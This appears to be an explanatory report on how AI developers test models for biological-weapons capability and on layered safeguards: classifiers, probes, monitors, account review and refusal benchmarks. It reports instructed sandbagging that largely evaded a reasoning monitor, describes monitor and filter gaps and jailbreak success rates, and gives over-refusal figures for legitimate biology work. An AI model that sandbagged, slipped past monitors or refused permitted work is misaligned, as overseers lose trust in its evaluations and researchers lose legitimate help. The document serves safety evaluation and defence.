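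The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of the deliberate errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it lowered its own biology scores, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be.

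### Tests for the higher threshold

To check for Critical capability, OpenAI uses four tests in which the model predicts the results of real experiments on proteins and viruses. Three of them use unpublished data, so the model cannot look up the answers. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On one, the threshold was 0.600 and Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

These thresholds are much less firmly established than the ones for High. OpenAI calls them preliminary and based the three new ones partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The experiments are also harmless stand-ins, some quite unlike anything a weapon-maker would do. OpenAI is retiring two older tests because they had worse problems. In one, a label in the test software revealed that exactly one of the five options was right, and some early versions of the model detected this. The other scored the model's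 designs against another AI system's predictions instead of laboratory results.

All four tests concern the design of something new. A model can also reach Critical by completing the whole process without human intervention, and OpenAI has only begun to test for that. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of harmless laboratory work in a well-equipped automated facility. The model had to handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data with no further guidance. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

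### What experts can find

Experts who question a model freely can notice things that a fixed test misses. Before releasing ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI gave seven specialists three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. The specialists rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. They also found incorrect details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

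Two virologists from SecureBio spent about ten hours with the same product. They found it better than earlier models at locating obscure publications and able to handle several parts of a project in one request. Testers who use a live product don't fully control what they are testing. Partway through SecureBio's testing, the agent stopped working through long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, and on two sets of questions it did worse than o3, an older OpenAI model.

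Experts who test a model can only guess how much it would help a novice. They may overestimate the help because they recognise wrong answers quickly and know what to ask next. They may also underestimate it because they spend only a few hours with the model, while a determined person could spend months.

Expert judgments about whether a model can help develop new weapons are even harder for outsiders to assess. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two specialists in pandemic science to check whether vague, open-ended prompts would produce dangerous new ideas. They reported that the model "shows weakness" at this and struggles to combine known concepts creatively. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing them could itself draw attention to harmful ideas, but readers have little to assess beyond the experts' conclusion.

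### Novices in a real laboratory

A controlled trial can measure how novices perform, which experts would otherwise have to guess. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. The main endpoint was completing the whole series of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with the models did, compared with 6.6% of the group without them.

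If the two groups were about the same size, those percentages mean that four people finished with the models and five without. One more success with the models would have made the groups roughly equal. The trial is good evidence against a large effect, such as half the novices finishing with a model's help, but it had far too few finishers to detect a modest one.

A later estimate from the trial was that novices were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each task with a model, though the interval includes no effect. Small gains like this could add up across tasks, but the ratio shouldn't be multiplied for each task. If it applied separately to three tasks in a row, a novice would be 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as likely to complete all three, and about 14 people in the group with models would have finished, rather than the four who did.

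The results fit the specialists' view that inexperienced users of ChatGPT agent would still need practical skills, but they are much weaker evidence about the better models of late 2026. A wet-lab study coordinated through the Frontier Model Forum is meant to add more such evidence. It will be most useful if it tests current models on tasks that a reasonable share of novices can finish, because otherwise it could again end up comparing four people with five. A shared study could also mean that each developer doesn't have to recruit its own group of novices without AI.

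### Failing to rule out danger

Suppose the company with the school chatbot gives the chatbot a mock history exam. If it scores 10 out of 100, the company has good reason to think it can't help anyone pass the real exam. A score of 90 doesn't prove that pupils will do better with the chatbot's help, but the company can no longer use the mock exam to argue that they won't.

Anthropic calls the same situation in biology a "zone of ambiguity". To prove that a model is dangerous, a developer would need something closer to a trial in which novices with the model clearly outperformed novices without it.

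Anthropic first activated its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI first activated its own for ChatGPT agent in July. Both acted as a precaution, without proof that the model had reached the capability that requires safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

ChatGPT agent's results on the written tests were mixed. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It scored below the median expert on errors in published procedures, and below the 80% line on tacit knowledge. OpenAI activated the safeguards anyway because its previous models had been "on the cusp" of High. It reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold, even if none looked important alone.

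This reasoning is sound, since a developer that waited for a trial like that of Hong and colleagues would have released newer models without the safeguards in the meantime. But it makes the High label less informative, because the label covers both models that clearly enable novices and models for which the developer merely can't rule this out. Once the tests are saturated, it is also hard to see how a model could ever lose the label. OpenAI says that further wet-lab studies may change its conclusion about Astra, but it doesn't specify what result would.

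### The latest determinations

OpenAI says in the risk assessment summary of Astra's system card that the model "reaches" High in biology and chemistry, but in the detailed section it says that it is treating the model as High as a precaution. Quoting only the summary makes the finding sound more certain than it is.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, also reach High in biology, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The commentator thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that results got slightly worse on the tests for High and improved a little overall on the tests for Critical. He doubts, without much confidence, that the models should be rated Critical.

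The decline is odd, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the best model for scientists and reports a record score on a test that includes interpreting biological data. The cause could be more refusals, since OpenAI also adjusted what the models refuse, or ordinary variation on nearly saturated tests. thezvi worries about sandbagging, but mostly as a general concern.

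Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 had all reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Both companies therefore place their leading models between their two thresholds.

A developer needs stronger evidence to say that a model falls short of the higher threshold than to say that it has reached the lower one. If the claim about the lower threshold is wrong, the developer applies unnecessary safeguards and frustrates researchers, but if the claim about the higher one is wrong, it may release a dangerous model with safeguards designed mostly for novices. In OpenAI's case, however, the claim about the higher threshold depends on the newer tests, which have preliminary thresholds and no established way to measure work done without people.

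### What developers report about their tests

Outsiders can check these judgements only if developers explain how they ran the tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria and covers only benchmarks, such as the written tests above.

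Under STREAM, a developer should explain which danger a test concerns and what result would rule the capability in or out. It should give the number of questions, an example, and the marking method. It should also identify the exact version of the model, say which safeguards were on, and describe how the testers tried to bring out its full ability. The developer should report how much the scores varied and how human experts performed, and say what would prove its conclusion wrong and how long its staff had to study the results before release. If some details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet all of these criteria with a bad test.

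*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. The reports came out before the standard did, so the companies could not have written them to score well on it. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, and they invited the companies to object. The three reports were among the most detailed available, so the findings probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

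Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion. The Gemini report was the least detailed, meeting at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria on any test. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23, and the o3 report met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

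Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the virology experts had taken a harder version of their test. OpenAI tested o3 on an easier version of the same virology test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version failed to show a real improvement.

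OpenAI now reports this better. In the Astra card, it uses the harder version and gives the number of questions, the number of experts and their average score. But readers can still easily compare the wrong figures, because the card includes two kinds of score that treat refusals differently. OpenAI's "refusal-adjusted" scores count refusals as correct, while the "refusal-corrected" scores it reports from SecureBio leave out refused questions. If a model answers six of ten questions correctly, gets two wrong and refuses two, it scores 80% by OpenAI's method and 75% by SecureBio's.

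One of SecureBio's scores, from a test of rare expertise called World-Class Biology, was also wrong for almost two months. Infobae reported that OpenAI corrected it on 30 October to account for Astra's use of web search. The correction put Astra 8.4 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 67.6% without web search, instead of 6. This was no reason to change Astra's High rating, because Astra was already above the threshold on three of OpenAI's own tests.

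Luckily, the mistake made Astra look more capable than it was under equal conditions, because web search had raised its results. Had the testers left search off for the new model alone, the mistake would have hidden part of its ability. OpenAI's original account of SecureBio's tests didn't mention web search, so readers couldn't notice the mismatch. STREAM asks for a full description of the test conditions, which would have given readers a chance to notice it, but none of the three 2025 reports provided one.

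## How the safeguards work, layer by layer

Developers guard against biological misuse at several points. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse harmful requests. Their software can block a request or stop an answer partway through, and their staff can close accounts or fix whatever trick got past the safeguards. Each layer works with different information, which largely determines what it misses.

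### Filtering the training data

The earliest layer is applied to the text a model learns from, months before anyone sends a request. A developer can remove documents that would teach dangerous biology. The Frontier Model Forum describes keyword filters, which drop documents containing particular terms, and trained classifiers, which detect subtler patterns. The developer only has to filter the text once, and filtering adds no delay to the model's answers. But every user loses access to the removed knowledge, including medical researchers.

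*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering with questions on "proxy" knowledge, which stands in for what a weapon-maker would need. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete a text instead of choosing from a list of options, and they lost little general ability. Filtering performed about as well as circuit-breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts on harmful content. Circuit-breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better on text completion and held up better on average against one kind of automatically generated attack.

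*Fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, is a harder test. Anyone who can fine-tune a filtered model can try to teach it what the filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* calls its safeguards "tamper-resistant" in its full title and concerns models whose weights anyone can download, where this kind of tampering is easiest. Anthropic is more cautious about its own filtering. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it disclosed that it had deliberately removed some training data to lower dangerous capabilities, but said that a sophisticated attacker with the model's weights could plausibly undo this by fine-tuning.

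Both claims can be true, because resistance to tampering means only that tampering takes more work. The attacker also has to find the missing material and recognise that it is correct, which is much harder for a novice than for a team of scientists. *Unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge after training instead of before, seems to be weaker. The Frontier Model Forum warns that modest effort may reverse it.

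Filtering also doesn't affect documents that a model finds by searching the web while it answers, so the later layers still have to deal with those.

### Training the model to refuse

If the model does have dangerous knowledge, a developer can train it not to share that knowledge. The developer first gives it examples of good refusals and good answers to imitate, then rewards responses chosen by people or by another AI model applying written principles. The trained model takes the whole conversation into account when it responds. Because a refusal is an ordinary response, this layer adds almost nothing to the cost or delay of each request.

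OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent using three categories of biological content. "Weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, which the model should always refuse. "High risk dual use" covers help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify or spread a self-replicating biological agent, even if the person is developing a vaccine. The model may discuss this content only in general terms. "Low risk dual use" covers conceptual explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

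This training alone produced a safe response about 88% of the time on difficult prompts from specialists trying to defeat it. Other layers had to handle the rest.

Refusal training changes what a model tends to say but doesn't remove its knowledge, so a jailbreak can still bring that knowledge out. Anthropic says many widely known universal jailbreaks get around the refusals of most current models that lack classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers on a sample of attack prompts. About 16% of the prompts worked on a model without refusal training, and about 14% worked on a model with it. Adding a classifier to screen questions reduced this to 2%, and adding a second to screen answers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, but the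 comparison still suggests that refusal training does little to stop determined attackers.

### How Anthropic builds a classifier

A user who persuades the model to help still has to get past the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers are based on a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it allows explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The school's list would allow an explanation of what caused a war and forbid the answer to question three.

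The classifier learns from examples, and a company can't easily collect thousands of real requests for weapons. Anthropic therefore had a model that doesn't refuse requests write questions in every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any remaining refusals. Anthropic then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and combining them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the same content in unfamiliar forms. It also had a model invent new attacks. Finally, it added a large pool of harmless material from contractors and trained a language model to distinguish harmful material from harmless material.

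The developer also has to choose the score above which the system blocks content. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless questions. The team tried many pairs of thresholds for its two classifiers, one on questions and one on answers. It kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms, so the level of protection depended partly on how many false alarms the company would accept. One limit was that the system could block at most 0.5% more of the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

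A written list makes the classifier easier to update, because the team can add a category, generate new examples and retrain it. But the classifier is unlikely to stop content that the list doesn't cover. In February 2026, Anthropic had not yet extended its classifiers to everything that might help with new weapons. It was also unsure whether any way of making that risk very low would justify the harm to beneficial research. A good test result for those classifiers was therefore weak evidence about the danger that CB-2 describes.

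### Checking the question and then the answer

An *input classifier* checks the user's prompt. It can stop an openly dangerous request before the model starts to respond, but it misses dangerous requests that look harmless. It also can't predict how detailed the reply will be, which matters in biology because the same question can have a textbook answer or a dangerous one.

An *output classifier* checks the answer. Chatbot users expect to see words immediately, so the classifier has to run while the answer is being written. At each *token* (a word or piece of a word), it gives a new score predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful. Suppose the threshold for stopping the answer is 0.6 and four successive words would score 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. The answer stops at the third word, even though the fourth would score below the threshold.

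What counts in use is therefore the highest score so far. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifier to match this by using the following score at token *t*:

pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the classifier's score for that token, and ω is a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The classifier learns from every token separately at first, and only from the highest score by the end. Learning only from the highest score matches real use better, but would make training unstable if done from the beginning.

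An output classifier can't remove text the user has already read. It also depends on the surrounding software to act on its decision. While people were attacking the first system, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. OpenAI acknowledges a similar weakness in ChatGPT agent, where forbidden information could appear briefly in a summary of the agent's work even though the monitor blocked the final answer. OpenAI believes such summaries are unlikely to contain enough detail to cause harm.

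The best-known figures for these classifiers come from Sharma and colleagues, who reported in January 2025 that their system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The paper's other headline result, that attackers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, is about a different system, though people often quote the two together. The system they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. The version with the low refusal rate came later and covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the broader list from the attack campaign, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

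### Lower costs in the second generation

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed a weakness in using one classifier for the question and another for the answer. An answer like "The third one is B" looks harmless to a classifier that can't see that the question was about the exam. Anthropic replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This was harder to fool but needed about 50% more computation than the pair.

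To reduce the cost, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier screened everything and passed on roughly the most suspicious 10%. It cost about a third as much to run as the large one, so screening the average exchange cost about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) as much as using the large classifier on everything. Newer models and better engineering reduced the cost further. Since a suspicious score from the small classifier only led to a second check, the team could set its threshold low without blocking many innocent users.

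The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. The team replaced it with a *linear probe*, which uses the numbers that the main model computes anyway while it writes an answer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

In this formula, ψ stands for the model's internal numbers, W for the weights and b for a constant, and σ turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

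A probe that uses so little compute could easily score text as harmful because of one odd word, so the team trained it on its average score over 16 consecutive tokens. The team also gave most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm score was highest. Otherwise, a harmful conversation with an innocent opening would have trained the probe to flag innocent openings.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do.

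The table gives the cost of each version relative to the previous generation and the share of real users' queries it refused.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, two separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

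The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the old safeguards' cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the old safeguards still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new ones would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the team had changed both the classifiers and the models they protected.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the team's own version of the previous generation had a rate of only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. Its main achievement is that it costs much less to run while resisting attack at least as well in the team's tests.

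The refusal rate is also an average over everyone who used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, most of whom were presumably not asking about biology. If one query in 100 concerned biology and all the refusals fell on those, 5% of biology queries would have been refused. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

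OpenAI also put a fast check in front of a slow one when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A small classifier first checks only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before giving a result, sorts the response into one of OpenAI's three categories or none. That classification determines whether the user may see the response. The monitor covers all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

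Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of harm, while OpenAI's checks whether the topic is biology. A topic is easier to recognise than harm, and a reasoning model can probably classify borderline answers better than a probe can. But OpenAI's approach sends every ordinary biology question through the slow check, so most of the delay falls on people who work in or study biology.

OpenAI published two accuracy measures for each stage. *Recall* is the share of the relevant content that a classifier catches, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. The topic classifier had a recall of 96% and a precision of 74% on content resembling normal traffic. The reasoning model had a recall of 84% and a precision of 65%, so it missed about one in six of the responses it should have caught, and about one in three of its flags was wrong. OpenAI deliberately made the reasoning model's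 test hard by including borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version, so the model probably does better in everyday use. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to miss less.

OpenAI's two-stage monitor blocks a response only if both stages flag it, because the reasoning model checks only what the topic classifier has flagged. Two independent layers would give more protection, since either could block a response on its own. The topic classifier saves a great deal of computing, but it doesn't help the monitor catch anything the reasoning model would miss. The 4% of biology content that the classifier misses never reaches the reasoning model, which is much more sophisticated.

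The approach has spread since then. Anthropic cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which came out a few weeks after ChatGPT agent, as an example of another company adopting classifiers similar to Anthropic's. By September 2026, OpenAI was also reporting better behaviour from the model itself, saying that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The improvement included severe cases in which the danger came from the wider context instead of an explicit request. The comparison covers many kinds of harm, so it is only indirect evidence about biology.

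Google DeepMind has committed to the same broad types of layer. Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose 2025 taxonomy lists refusal training and automated monitoring of prompts and answers as measures that every member names in its framework. The taxonomy gives no thresholds, costs or error rates for any company, so it can't be used to compare Google's layers with the ones above.

### Slower review and closed accounts

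Classifiers that run during a conversation have to be fast and use little compute. A developer can also review conversations afterwards, when it has time to use a stronger model and look for patterns across many exchanges. Anthropic listed this "offline monitoring" among its planned layers in May 2025, mainly to discover jailbreaks in use. By February 2026, it had made this monitoring a lower priority because the results weren't "actionable enough". A year-old list of safeguards may therefore no longer describe what a developer does.

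OpenAI also reviews conversations afterward to find jailbreaks and users it should ban. Automated systems scan conversations with ChatGPT agent, and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, help decide which accounts to ban. The company also tries to stop banned users from returning under other names, and may inform the police in extreme cases. In a trial, it ran two days of conversations from invited attackers through this process. Every active attacker ended up in the high-risk queue, and staff banned them all. The result is encouraging, but these attackers were sending dangerous requests as fast as they could, and a more patient attacker would be harder to spot.

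Account review can end a long project even if no single question looked alarming. It can't prevent the first harmful answer, and it takes up experts' time and intrudes on users' privacy. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviews may also flag researchers whose legitimate work resembles an attack, and that attackers can spread their questions over several accounts. The Forum also lists an experimental alternative called "tar pitting", in which the developer secretly slows down or degrades its answers to a user it suspects. If the suspicion is wrong, a legitimate researcher could receive bad information without knowing it.

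OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on the assumption that making a weapon would require help over weeks or months, which would give reviewers time to act. Anthropic says it isn't sure of this, since a novice might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic thinks its classifiers would still reduce the risk in that case, but it is less confident about how much.

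Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of having a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates misuse across many users with little or no human involvement. The company's first efforts will concentrate on cyber attacks, so better tools for this layer may come to biology late.

These layers work only on traffic where the developer has switched them on. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts through its own service and those of Amazon and Google to check that all of them block the same content. Such tests can find gaps only on the routes they include. When Anthropic described them in February 2026, its classifiers were still not running on the contractors' exchanges that Constantin later reported.

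### Repairing a jailbreak

When one of these layers fails, the developer has to find out and repair it. OpenAI looks for jailbreaks on social media, in its own traffic and in reports from researchers it pays for finding them. Its staff check that they can reproduce the jailbreak and that the monitors missed it. They then patch the automated systems, update the policy and the tests, and decide whether the model needs more training. Anthropic also pays outside companies to search criminal forums for jailbreaks on sale. How and how quickly it responds depends on how widely known a jailbreak is, how well the model still performs under it, and how much a repair would inconvenience legitimate users.

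Retraining a classifier takes time, and each change can create new false alarms or vulnerabilities. Before using a significantly changed classifier, Anthropic generally runs a new reward programme to test it.

In 2025, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to about 73 days a year. By February 2026, the company knew of no such public jailbreak since it launched the classifiers the previous May, which was better than predicted. But jailbreaks that testers reported privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. The prediction also doesn't cover jailbreaks that attackers discover and keep secret, which the company can't fix until it finds them too.

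The classifiers in use also keep changing because developers constantly repair them. Anthropic's reward programmes from April to September 2026 covered three generations of its biological classifiers. A test result from the spring may therefore describe a system that the company had replaced by the autumn.

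## Measuring refusals of plain requests and the cost to legitimate biology

The simplest test of these layers is to ask a model dangerous questions, without trying to trick it, and count the refusals. The tester also has to ask harmless questions to measure over-refusal. Some of these should closely resemble the dangerous ones, because almost any chatbot will answer an obviously harmless question, such as how photosynthesis works.

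### BioTIER

SecureBio built its BioTIER benchmark this way. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how 15 specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts by hand and approved each one by consensus over three rounds of review. They sorted the prompts into three sets:

- 249 prompts ask for the narrow knowledge most useful for causing a catastrophe. Models should refuse them for everyone except a few specially vetted safety testers.
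- 149 prompts concern dual-use research. Models should refuse them for the general public but answer them for verified researchers.
- 144 prompts are harmless, and models should always answer them. Ten of the 24 themes in this set are deliberately close to the boundary, such as well-known facts about risky subjects.

The prompts vary in tone, length and directness, so a model can't pass just by reacting to words like "weaponization".

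SecureBio gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers, as a single question without tools. A question blocked by the developer's filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. A useful answer accompanied by warnings counted as an answer, and vague background information counted as a refusal.

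DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the 398 risky prompts in the first two sets, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%, answering only about 14. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, wrongly refusing about 34. Those wrong refusals were mostly on prompts near the boundary between harmless and risky, so the score probably overstates how often Sonnet would refuse an ordinary biology student's questions.

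The averages also hid a gap in one theme, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons. This theme accounted for 42–45% of the risky prompts that the four most cautious models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 94.1% of the risky prompts overall, but about ten of the roughly 23 it answered were in this theme. A limit on the overall answer rate, like xAI's 1 in 20, would not reveal such a weakness.

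A high score on the risky prompts is evidence only of how a model handles direct questions asked once. SecureBio has not yet tested long conversations, other languages or jailbreaks. It also doesn't grade the answers, so a model that gives a dangerous-sounding but wrong answer gets the same score as one that gives accurate help. Because developers can get the prompts, they could train a model to refuse those specific prompts, and SecureBio keeps a hidden set of prompts to detect this. Several AI companies helped fund the benchmark's development, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no say in its content.

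One developer's score also doesn't show how hard it is to get an answer elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts at least some of the time.

### Scores that change within weeks

SecureBio tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, using the same prompts and grading. The table gives the share of risky prompts each model refused.

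| Model | May | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says that scores change "from one day to the next" because developers keep modifying their safeguards. The published comparison shows that a score can be badly out of date within two months, and the changes are too large to be random variation between runs. It doesn't establish daily changes, because the two runs were weeks apart.

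The increase in Gemini's refusals fairly clearly came from filters in Google's API, the connection through which other software uses the model. These filters produced none of its refusals in May and almost all of them in July. Gemini's score on harmless prompts barely changed, which suggests that a developer can sometimes refuse dangerous questions far more often without refusing many more legitimate ones.

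Testers therefore need to examine both the bare model and the whole product. Testing the bare model shows how much protection remains if the filters fail, while testing the product shows what a user can get. The product can also respond in ways that a simple count of refusals doesn't capture. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic's Fable 5 blocks a biology question, it openly switches the user to a weaker model. The tester then has to decide whether the weaker model's answer counts as a refusal.

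Developers have begun to use BioTIER in their own reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on all 542 prompts and notes that the benchmark measures refusals under a policy for general users. A version for vetted researchers should score lower. If it followed SecureBio's recommendations exactly, it would refuse only 249 of the 398 risky prompts, or 63%.

### Why a bare refusal rate misleads

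In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence argue that ranking models by how often they refuse gives the wrong order. They wrote 141 prompts about protein design in 47 groups of three. Each group applies the same task to three proteins: one from the human body, one from a fairly dangerous organism, and one that is a toxin or comes from a tightly regulated pathogen. A difference in refusals within a group should therefore reflect the perceived danger of the protein.

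They tested 19 models in May 2026, five times on each prompt. Refusal rates ranged from below 1% to about 95%. To measure how well a model distinguishes between the levels of risk, they used Youden's J:

J = (share of the riskiest prompts refused) − (share of the benign prompts refused)

J is the share of the riskiest prompts that a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts that it refuses. A model that refuses 95% of the riskiest prompts and 90% of the benign ones has a J of 0.05. One that refuses 80% of the riskiest and 5% of the benign has a J of 0.75, although it refuses less often overall.

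Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused the most prompts, about 95%. A third of the prompts were benign, so it must have refused at least 84% of those, and its J can't have been higher than about 0.16. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the riskiest prompts.

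However, J is only as reliable as the risk labels. RefusalBench assigns these by rule, mostly from official lists of pathogens and toxins, and even its riskiest prompts describe legitimate research. One asks for a protein that binds to a toxin, as an antivenom does. A model that helps with this scores lower, even though many biologists would want it to help.

The researchers also wrote 15 prompts with no legitimate framing, which any well-protected model should refuse. Eight of the 19 models refused them at least 95% of the time. Three almost never refused, which is a much clearer failure than a low J.

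The *system prompt*, the instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message, also affected the results. Weidener and colleagues tested four other system prompts on five models, using a quarter of the test prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for the other three. A company that builds a biology app on one of those three could therefore see very different refusal rates from the published ones.

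A simple refusal rate also misses partial answers. Nine of 18 leading models often did part of a high-risk task while adding caveats and leaving out important elements. Such an answer may be a good compromise or may still reveal harmful information, depending on what the model left out.

### Agents that do biological work

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, often using files and software tools, so one refusal can stop a whole analysis. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 "Routine" tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional "Red-Team" tasks that conceal a hazard. In most Red-Team tasks, the request looks harmless and the danger becomes clear only when the agent analyses an attached data file.

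Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, agents refused 7–74% of the Routine tasks and 1–62% of the Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the Routine tasks, which are legitimate work, than of the Red-Team tasks. Most refusals came from developers' filters, which blocked the task before the model began to reason. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks and the model declined 4%.

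The test's design made this result more likely, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the filters than it seems. The Routine tasks are full of words like "pathogen", while the experts who wrote the Red-Team tasks avoided such words and hid the danger where a text filter was unlikely to find it. The test does show that these filters depend heavily on wording and can miss dangers in data, but not how often they would miss a dangerous request in ordinary use.

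Wintermute and colleagues also found that models that refused more Routine tasks refused more Red-Team tasks (a correlation of 0.91). They took this as a sign that the wording triggered both kinds of refusal, but the same correlation would appear if some developers were stricter than others about everything.

The team hopes that agents will catch more hidden dangers if developers let them reason about the biology. When it asked agents to judge the tasks instead of doing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13%. However, GPT-5.5's own refusals of Routine tasks rose to 20% in one set-up. The small gain in detection came with many more false alarms, though both figures are uncertain because the filters blocked so many runs.

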